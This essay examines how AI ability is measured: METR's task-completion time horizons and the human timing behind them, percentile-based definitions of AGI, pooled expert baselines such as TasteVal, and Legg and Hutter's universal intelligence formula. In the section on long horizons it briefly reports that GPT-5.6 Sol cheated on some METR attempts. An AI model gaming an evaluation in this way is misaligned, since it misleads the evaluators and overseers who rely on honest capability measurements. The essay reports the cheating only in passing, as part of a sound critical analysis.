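Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time people need for the task and h is the model's time horizon. The slope β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero, so p is 50%.

METR takes its formula from item response theory but sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long humans take to complete it. A model's horizon therefore doesn't depend on which other models METR has tested, and it is measured in minutes and hours instead of an abstract unit like the AIQ's odds.

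These are some of the results, as Kwa and colleagues report for GPT-2 and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, for the others:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that the time horizon of AI models has doubled every seven months since 2019, and that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

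### What a horizon of five hours means

The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) opens with the question of what it means to say that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's exact values for this model on the original tasks were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two values are enough to reconstruct the whole curve of success rate against task length. The rest of this example is arithmetic based on them rather than a result from METR.

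The formula is easier to use when rewritten as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1. Since 4 hours 49 minutes is 289 minutes,

4 = (289 / 27)^β, so β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585

Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 2^−0.585, or about 0.67, so the odds fall by about a third. For a 16-hour (960-minute) task, the odds are (289 / 960)^0.585 ≈ 0.50, and the predicted success rate is 0.50 / 1.50, or about one in three.

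So a horizon of five hours is not a limit. Opus 4.5 should complete a good many tasks three times as long as its horizon, and fail at a fifth of the tasks that take people 27 minutes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method correctly, but first introduces the score, misleadingly, as based on the longest task a model can complete.

"Half the time" is also misleading because it suggests that the model has an even chance on each five-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that every attempt had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs. The figure would be only about 60% if the curve gave the correct probability of success for every task and the attempts were independent. So a model at its horizon can largely be described as succeeding every time on some tasks of that length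 and never on others.

### The people METR timed

Most of the people were contractors with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the models, and METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's own staff did the tasks that took under a minute, using a web app that timed them more precisely.

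Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a rating of two hours. The team estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Seven machine-learning tasks are rated at eight hours by design. People worked on them for about that long, and their average score became the pass mark for models. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that tasks in the current set of 228 usually have about four attempts each, and report that 29% of the ratings are an expert's value instead of a usable measurement.

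Some of the measured time has little to do with difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit an answer.

METR leaves out failed attempts for two reasons. It couldn't collect nearly enough attempts to work out how the chance of success on each task rises with time. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or lack of expertise in the task's field. The pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more, much as ARC Prize's bonuses did.

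But leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. If three people solve a task in six hours and three others give up after ten, the task is rated at six hours. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, and on many of the longest they succeeded less than half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included, and they rose by 28% to 47%.

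Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people. It was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, and it was shorter than the 110 minutes the paper gives for OpenAI's o3. The researchers consider the human figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. They are probably right, but an eight-hour horizon still doesn't mean that a model is as good as a professional given eight hours. It means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that many professionals failed, and METR took the eight-hour figure only from those who succeeded.

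### Newcomers and maintainers

The contractors were good programmers but new to the code. To see how much this mattered, METR took issues from one of its own code repositories and compared the contractors with the people who maintain it. One error took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. On the four issues with times for both, the contractors were 5 to 18 times slower, and one contractor spent nearly two hours on a fix that wasn't good enough to use.

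The models' success rates were about what the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times held for all of METR's tasks, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would equal between 16 minutes and an hour of a maintainer's time. The real difference is probably smaller, because METR designed its main tasks to need little background knowledge. But much professional work does need it, so an employer can't tell from METR's chart how much of an experienced employee's day a model could take over.

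This choice of people does not necessarily affect the growth rate. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would be the same. But an error that is larger for easy tasks than for hard ones would change the doubling time. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the human times were annotators' estimates. METR's contractors tried four problems rated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two problems rated at one to four hours did take two to three hours. Underestimating the times for easy problems shortens the horizons of weaker models. Kwa and colleagues think this may be why the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was only about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models of the same period.

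ErnestScribbler's recalculation suggests that the trend in METR's horizons is more reliable than their level. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then have ratings that are too short. This possibility remains untested.

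### Whether long tasks are hard tasks

The time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. On METR's tasks they generally are, and the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. But the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would over a narrower range.

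The relationship between human time and difficulty for models can disappear within a narrower range. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and compared it with human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for models than a 3-minute one. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

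Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models, but there are exceptions in both directions. The repository issue that METR's maintainers found easiest was writing simple comments in ten Python files. It took them less than five minutes, but three models from 2024 failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. A contractor took 93 minutes, so whether the task is short depends on who does it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as other things that are quick for people and hard for models. The question in Humanity's Sixth Sense about whether a vehicle fits between two parked cars is of this kind.

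Tasks that are slow for people can also be easy for a model. One type of question in the AIQ benchmark requires finding the copy of a long series. Checking 1,600 digits against four candidates would take a careful person a long time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got every question of that type right.

The link between human time and model success is also weaker outside METR's tasks. METR tried the method on other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data, and found a low correlation between the two on questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a poor predictor of model success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

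Even in software, a task's length doesn't fully predict how well models do on it. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. With each additional kind, models' success rate fell about 8 percentage points further below what the task's length predicted. None of METR's tasks had more than eight of the 16, while writing a good research paper would have at least nine. However, success rates rose about as fast over time on the messier tasks as on the others.

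### The defence and the critics

METR's main argument for using human time is that ordinary benchmarks can't show progress over many years. No test is both easy enough for GPT-2 to partly pass and hard enough to challenge current models. Human time can be used to measure both, and people who know nothing about AI can understand it. *Is there a half-life* calls it a common currency for very different tasks and says the clear trend suggests that METR is measuring something real.

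The clear trend is good evidence that something real is improving, but weaker evidence that minutes are the right unit for it. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an abstract ability score for each model, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the time horizons from their own better-fitting model. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. (The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, does without human times altogether.)

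In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks but called the premise flawed. One of his examples is a program to match payments across currencies and time zones, which METR's experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to write. The specification is 3,000 words long and has many special cases. A long list of rules probably slows a person down more than a model, which has the whole text in its context, so part of those 23 hours may reflect human memory and reading speed.

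He later objected, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that 50% success is a low bar, since the main problem with these models is their unreliability. The curve for Opus 4.5, for example, would give a horizon of about two minutes at 95% success and seven seconds at 99%, but nobody has measured those values. Kwa and colleagues warn that measuring such high success rates requires a very large set of tasks with almost no errors, because a few faulty tasks would keep even a perfect model below 99%.

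Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the tasks as contrived and the human sample as very small and biased. The sample is indeed small, and few people have the contractors' education, a kind of detail that Wei and colleagues ask researchers to report in their review of human baselines. The contractors' skill probably makes the tasks look shorter, while their unfamiliarity with the code makes them look longer. Neither effect would produce a steady rise over six years, so the criticism of the sample casts much more doubt on the individual horizons than on the trend. The criticism of the tasks is harder to answer, because METR can only guess how models would do on work that software can't mark.

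Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives some evidence on this from OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. He reports that the real research tasks models complete with 80% success are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest, and that at OpenAI their length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. He mainly criticizes the extrapolations, and he used little or no data from Anthropic, but his evidence is about real work, which is what most readers of the chart want to know about.

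### Beyond sixteen hours

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new horizons were within the old margins of error. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so solving one more of these raises a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

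The best models fail so few tasks that there is almost no data to fix the upper end of the curve. Lee points out that the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", and METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

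The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends even more on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated. Its three scoring methods give estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a year and a half of progress.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Four attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 6,400 hours. At the $144 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use as the cost of a Google engineer, that comes to about $920,000, and many attempts at tasks this long would fail. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody knows whether human time would still track difficulty at that length. The line could go flat again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes.

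METR published a new set of results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concede in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. These tasks extend the scale, but their times are estimates, and measured times were already scarce for the longest tasks.

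The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Knowing how long a person takes on these tasks would add little to either result, because working time doesn't measure the quality of the work.

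## Definitions of AGI by human percentile

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) name a person whom the system has to match, so they depend on the choice of people even more directly than METR's time horizon, which depends on whom METR timed. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". Whether they were right depends partly on which person they had in mind, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

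### Whom the system has to match

Shane Legg, who helped popularize the term AGI, described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), including Legg, note that this description doesn't specify which tasks or which people. To specify the people, they use a scale based on percentiles of skilled adults. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. The researchers placed the chatbots of 2023 below all of these, at the "Emerging" level. They wanted several levels instead of a single threshold so that people could discuss progress and risks in stages, as engineers do with the standard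 levels of driving automation.

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the skill in question. For example, they judge its English writing against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the standard much higher for rare skills. If a share q of adults has a skill, and all of them are better at it than everyone else, the median skilled adult is in the top q/2 of all adults. If 95% of adults can read, the median reader is in the top 47.5%, close to the median of all adults. If one adult in 500 can translate legal contracts, the median translator is in the top 1 in 1,000. A system that was "Competent" at most tasks would match the typical translator at translating and the typical accountant at accounting, which hardly any person could do.

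Researchers easily lose track of the requirement to compare AI with skilled people. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, although their rule requires comparing it with people who can draw. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites their "Competent" level but describes it as median human level, without the word "skilled". It adds that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are.

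In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) chose a well-educated adult as the reference because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They rejected the combined knowledge of well-educated people, a "superhuman aggregate", as the standard because they wanted to define human-level AI, not a system that could do the work of a whole economy. They tested ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

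Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a "well-educated adult", but they explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything they test, not someone with a college degree. Their sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the aims of the Congress of Vienna and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and few graduates could answer all three.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this definition highly for specifying its reference group precisely and comparing systems with population norms. Burnell and colleagues, in their Google DeepMind framework, instead list it among efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their judgement seems fairer, because a system earns points by succeeding at tasks, regardless of what share of well-educated adults would succeed at them.

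The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional. An "Expert" AGI has to meet the same percentile, but among adults who have the skill, whether or not they are professionals. For chess, that group includes people who play once a year. A professional standard suits questions about jobs, since an employer compares a system with people who do the work for a living.

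Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, sets the highest standard. According to The News' *New AGI benchmark*, he said in a panel discussion that he had always defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. As a test, he suggested training a system only on material from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to the report, the reason for this standard is the importance of the human brain. That makes sense if AI is being compared with the human brain in general rather than with a typical person, because anything that any brain has achieved then counts as a human ability. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly reserves "full" AGI for systems that do everything even the most capable people do, and uses weaker terms for systems at the average or expert level.

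| Definition | Whom the system has to match | On what |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" | The median adult who has the skill | Most cognitive tasks |
| Morris and colleagues, "Expert" | The 90th percentile of those adults | Most cognitive tasks |
| Morris and colleagues, "Exceptional" | The 99th percentile of those adults | Most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | Ten abilities |
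| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional | Professional work |
| Hassabis | Anyone, including Einstein | All human cognitive abilities |

Passing the Einstein test would be very strong evidence of ability in physics, but failing it would be only weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. Other physicists in 1911 were generally intelligent and had the same knowledge as Einstein, but did not develop general relativity. A model trained only on texts from before 1911 might also fail simply because it had far less to learn from than current models do. A system that found the theory but could do nothing else would not be general. Morris and colleagues make this distinction when they call AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, superhuman but narrow.

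### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, whose team includes Legg and Morris, proposed a way to turn such definitions into measurements. They divide the mind into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which is producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching to another approach

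The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

The evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an outside party should check them. They should vary in format and difficulty, and include some that people find easy and AI systems find hard. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score.

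Burnell and colleagues want the comparison group to be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want a wide sample because they are interested in the whole range of human ability. They require this much schooling because practical situations call for knowledge that people usually acquire by the end of it. The result still depends on which population is sampled, since the same system could be at different percentiles among Norwegians and Indians.

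Nobody can apply the whole framework yet because several faculties lack good tests. Google therefore ran a public competition to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April 2026, according to @IT's *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026), a Japanese news report.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles for a system. A system that scores below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some practical situations. A system that scores above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample and will probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

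### Most people would fail

The second profile sounds like a description of a slightly above-average person, but few people have it. Half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were independent of one another, the share above the median on all ten would be

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Mental abilities are positively correlated, so the true share is higher. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and that every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, a little more than the typical 0.45 for mental tests. We can then write a person's score on faculty i as

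Xᵢ = (Zᵢ − Z₀) / √2

Z₀ is a random number that affects all ten of the person's scores, and Z₁ to Z₁₀ are random numbers for the ten faculties. All eleven are drawn independently from the same bell curve. Z₀ accounts for half the variance of each score, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median on faculty i whenever Zᵢ is larger than Z₀, and above it on all ten whenever Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

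Ten people in eleven would therefore have what Burnell and colleagues call significant cognitive weaknesses. The exact share depends on the correlations, which nobody can know until people take the tests. But even if every pair correlated at 0.8, only about 23% of people would be above the median on everything.

The claim that such a system matches at least half of the sample is likewise true only of each faculty separately. A system exactly at the median on all ten faculties would outperform only one person in eleven on every one of them, and everyone else would beat it on at least one. A system with the third profile, at the 99th percentile on every faculty, would outperform at least 90% of people on all ten, whatever the correlations. With correlations of 0.5, about 1 person in 100,000 would have that profile.

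How a definition combines the abilities therefore matters as much as the percentile it names. With correlations of 0.5, Z₀ is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven numbers, so a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of the faculties from zero to ten. A rule that required at least eight of the ten would pass 3 people in 11, and one that required at least six would pass 5 in 11. Morris and colleagues say only "most" tasks and don't fix a share. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent even though their abilities are also uneven.

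Hendrycks and colleagues instead add up the ten scores, so a strength can make up for a weakness. They warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% overall with zero for storing memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, though that analogy fits a rule based on the lowest score better than a sum. They recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the total.

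Google DeepMind's sample would allow a fairer test, because each person would have a score on every faculty. The researchers could report what share of people pass the rule applied to the system, or how the system's weakest faculty compares with people's weakest faculties. If scores on different faculties had correlations of 0.5, a typical person's weakest faculty would be at about the 14th percentile. A system whose lowest score was at the 30th percentile would fail the median test, even though its weakest faculty would rank higher than most people's weakest faculties.

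Current systems still have gaps, which can be much deeper than those of people. Someone at the 14th percentile for memory still remembers what happened yesterday, while GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that such gaps disqualify the models in the study by Hendrycks and colleagues as AGI, since they would have to match the well-educated adult across the whole profile.

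Morris and colleagues suggest that a simpler way to show that a system is not an AGI at a given level is to find tasks that people can typically do but the system can't. Rojas reports that Google DeepMind now offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the leading models still get wrong, through a hackathon for Humanity's First Exam, its test of elementary questions.

### What a sample of people leaves out

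Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample, however representative, is likely to cover the full range of human ability, so they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile on everything.

A sample of 1,000 people shows how large the gap is. The chance that it includes at least one person with a 1-in-10,000 ability is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

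Nine out of ten samples of 1,000 people would contain nobody with the mathematical ability of the most gifted children in the American talent searches. Researchers would need a sample of about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one person at that level. A system could therefore outperform everyone in a sample of 1,000 and still be well below the best people in any large city.

In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues consider a stronger test, in which the system would have to match the best person in the sample on every faculty. They mention a difficulty with it, which is that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. (Their drawing of the third profile nevertheless shows a system above the sample maximum on all ten.)

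The difficulty is easiest to see if we assume that an ability follows a bell curve and put it on the IQ scale. If researchers drew many samples of 1,000 people, these are the ranges within which three possible reference points would fall 95% of the time:

| Reference point | Range on the IQ scale |
|---|---|
| Median | 99 to 101 |
| 99th percentile (the tenth-best person) | 132 to 139 |
| Best person | 140 to 161 |

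Two teams that followed the same protocol could get maximums 20 points apart just because different people took part. These ranges also assume that the bell curve holds in the tail. Without that assumption, the sample provides very little evidence about how much better the best people outside it might be.

A maximum also rises with the size of the sample. On the same scale, the top score among 100 people would average about 138, among 1,000 about 149, and among 10,000 about 158. A definition that used the maximum would become stricter as researchers tested more people, even if human ability stayed the same. A larger sample makes the median more precise but doesn't raise it.

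Testing a sample of people cannot confirm that an AI system has reached the top level on the scale by Morris and colleagues, which is outperforming 100% of humans. Testers can confirm it for chess, where tournaments and ratings have already identified the best players in the world, but not for metacognition or social cognition, where nobody knows who the best people are.

### One person, a team, or the best of everyone

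The way researchers combine people's results can also change the human score as much as the choice of people does. In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition in which teams of people worked on FrontierMath, its set of very difficult math problems. Such a contest gives at least three human scores: the average team's, the best team's, and the share of problems that at least one team solved.

These scores can be far apart. Imagine eight teams that each solve 20% of the problems. If they all solve the same ones, the pooled score is also 20%. If their successes are independent, the share that at least one team solves is

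1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

A model that solved half of the problems would then score far above any single team but far below the teams' pooled result, so a headline could say that it had beaten human mathematicians or lost to them. The 100% human score that ARC Prize gives for ARC-AGI-3 is also a pooled score.

The pooled score also depends on how many teams take part. In the same example, it would be 59% with four teams instead of eight. The pooled score is useful for finding out whether humans can solve a problem at all, but it doesn't describe what any one person or team can do.

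*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with the best human attempt on each task. It is meant to measure how well models design experiments in AI research and learn from the results, without also testing how well they write code. So the model or person being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding model, Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on a single powerful chip. In one example task, which is not part of the test itself, the model or person must choose the best training text for a small language model from billions of words of unfiltered web pages in nine languages.

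The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. With eight tasks, each had three experts on average. The best of three people chosen at random from a field is, on average, at its 75th percentile, and the best of two is at its 67th. TasteVal's "expert baseline" is therefore something like a good expert, better than a typical one but not the best in the world. It is also a different person on each task, so no individual achieved all the results.

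Jaffe and Sherburn score a model by how much computing time it needs to reach the same result as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.7 and 1.6, but their margins of error include 1, so they may be no better than the baseline. Opus 5.5 had a smaller lead in the quality of its final results, which were 14% better than the experts'.

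The comparison favours the people in one respect, because the models' scores are averages over up to six attempts at each task, while the human baseline comes from the best attempt. A typical expert would presumably have scored below the baseline, so a model that matches the baseline is probably better than most of the experts. But the baseline would rise if more people took part. With ten experts per task, the best would be at about the 91st percentile of the field, and Opus 5.5's lead might disappear.

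The experts' tools also matter. They had the same coding model as the AI systems, but they were not allowed AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. Morris and colleagues discuss a similar choice for self-driving cars. People now drive with automatic braking and other aids, so comparing a self-driving car with an unaided driver would not show whether the car makes roads safer. TasteVal likewise compares models with experts working without AI advice, although experts increasingly use it.

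### Do averages hide what matters?

One objection to all the definitions that use a median is that a system with average human ability in everything might have less impact than one with a single exceptional ability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that AGI has no clear finish line, because abilities arrive at different times. It recommends that governments instead watch three dangerous capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system could threaten national security without counting as AGI, for instance because it can't fold clothes.

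The objection is stronger in science. A few people make most of the great discoveries, and no one could have predicted general relativity from the work of the average physicist in 1911. If people hope AGI will solve problems nobody has solved, the median adult is the wrong reference, and Hassabis is right to look at what the best minds have done.

Requiring a system to match the human record in every field combines the abilities of many different people. The world chess champion, the best translator of Finnish poetry and the physicist who explains gravity are three specialists, and each is probably ordinary at what the other two do. A system that equalled all of them would do something no mind has ever done. Every person would fail this test, so failing it could not show that a system was less general than a person. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded the combined abilities of all well-educated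 people for much the same reason.

Some definitions of superintelligence deliberately use a pooled standard. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a system to outperform groups of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin. A pooled standard is reasonable for superintelligence, which is supposed to exceed what any person can do. Using the same standard for "human-level" AI confuses what one person can do with what humanity has achieved.

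The objection is right about decisions that depend on one ability, and the reply is right about generality. But if a definition requires expert results in everything in order to serve both purposes, a system can be dangerous or very useful for years before it qualifies. TasteVal illustrates the problem with setting the standard at rare achievements. A model sorted the submitted solutions by originality and found no essential part that was new to the scientific literature in any of the 540 from AI systems or in any from the human experts. A test that required such an invention would have failed all 24 experts, although Opus 5.5 had already beaten their best attempts at the work that AI companies want to automate.

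## Scales and problems that need no human norm

TasteVal's expert baseline would rise if more experts took part, and whether a system meets a definition of AGI that names a percentile depends on the population it is compared with. A scale that doesn't use human scores would avoid both problems. Researchers have tried to build one from mathematics, descriptions of tasks and the results of AI models. They have also tested models on problems that no person has solved. All of these attempts still depend on human judgement, but at different points, and it does more harm at some than at others.

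### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they summed it up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π, which can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. An environment μ is anything that gives the agent observations and rewards and accepts its actions. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes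 it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

Legg and Hutter give, as one example of an environment, a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and each correct guess earns a reward of 0.01. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" can expect a total of 0.50. If both coins are biased and land heads nine times in ten, one head comes up 18% of the time and two heads 81%. The same agent can then expect 0.18, while an agent that notices the bias after ten rounds and switches to "two" can expect about 0.75.

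If the shortest program for the fair game had 10 bits and the one for the biased game had 12 (both figures are invented), these two games would contribute the following to the agents' scores:

| | Weight | Always guesses "one" | Learns from the tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins, 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Biased coins, 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.00053 | 0.00067 |

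The full measure adds up products like these for infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because infinitely many equal weights would have an infinite sum. They gave simple environments more weight to reward Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests reward it too. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58.

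The measure uses no human scores, although it is based on people's definitions of human intelligence. That is hardly a fault, because a definition unrelated to what people mean by "intelligence" would define something else.

A more practical objection is that nobody can compute the score. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter accept that K can only be approximated. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) was a first attempt to turn the measure into a practical test.

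The weights also favour simple environments very strongly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's results on the others almost completely determine its score. An agent could therefore be hopeless in every environment above 100 bits and lose next to nothing. (A hundred bits is still enough for more than 10³⁰ different programs, so the environments that do count need not all be trivial.)

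### The choice of the reference machine

The most damaging objection is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on the reference machine, the abstract computer that runs it. Switching machines changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. This matters little when measuring the complexity of a long string of digits. But Legg and Hutter's formula uses the lengths as exponents, so 1,000 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

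Hutter himself, with Jan Leike, later proved how much this can change (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*). They start with any fixed way of behaving that a computer could carry out, such as always pressing the left button. They then describe an environment that works normally as long as the agent presses left, but gives no more reward once the agent presses anything else. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment has such a short program that it gets most of the weight.

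An agent that always presses left scores close to the maximum when measured with that machine. One can also choose a machine that gives a score close to the minimum to AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter designed to get the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Such machines are contrived, and two ordinary programming languages might rank most agents in much the same order. But a definition needs a principled reason to exclude the contrived machines, and nobody has found one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers accepting only machines that a good reference machine can imitate with a short program, but notes that someone must then choose that reference machine. In practice, people would probably pick one on which the environments that seem simple to them have short programs, so their judgement would determine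 the weights.

### Twenty people against a learning program

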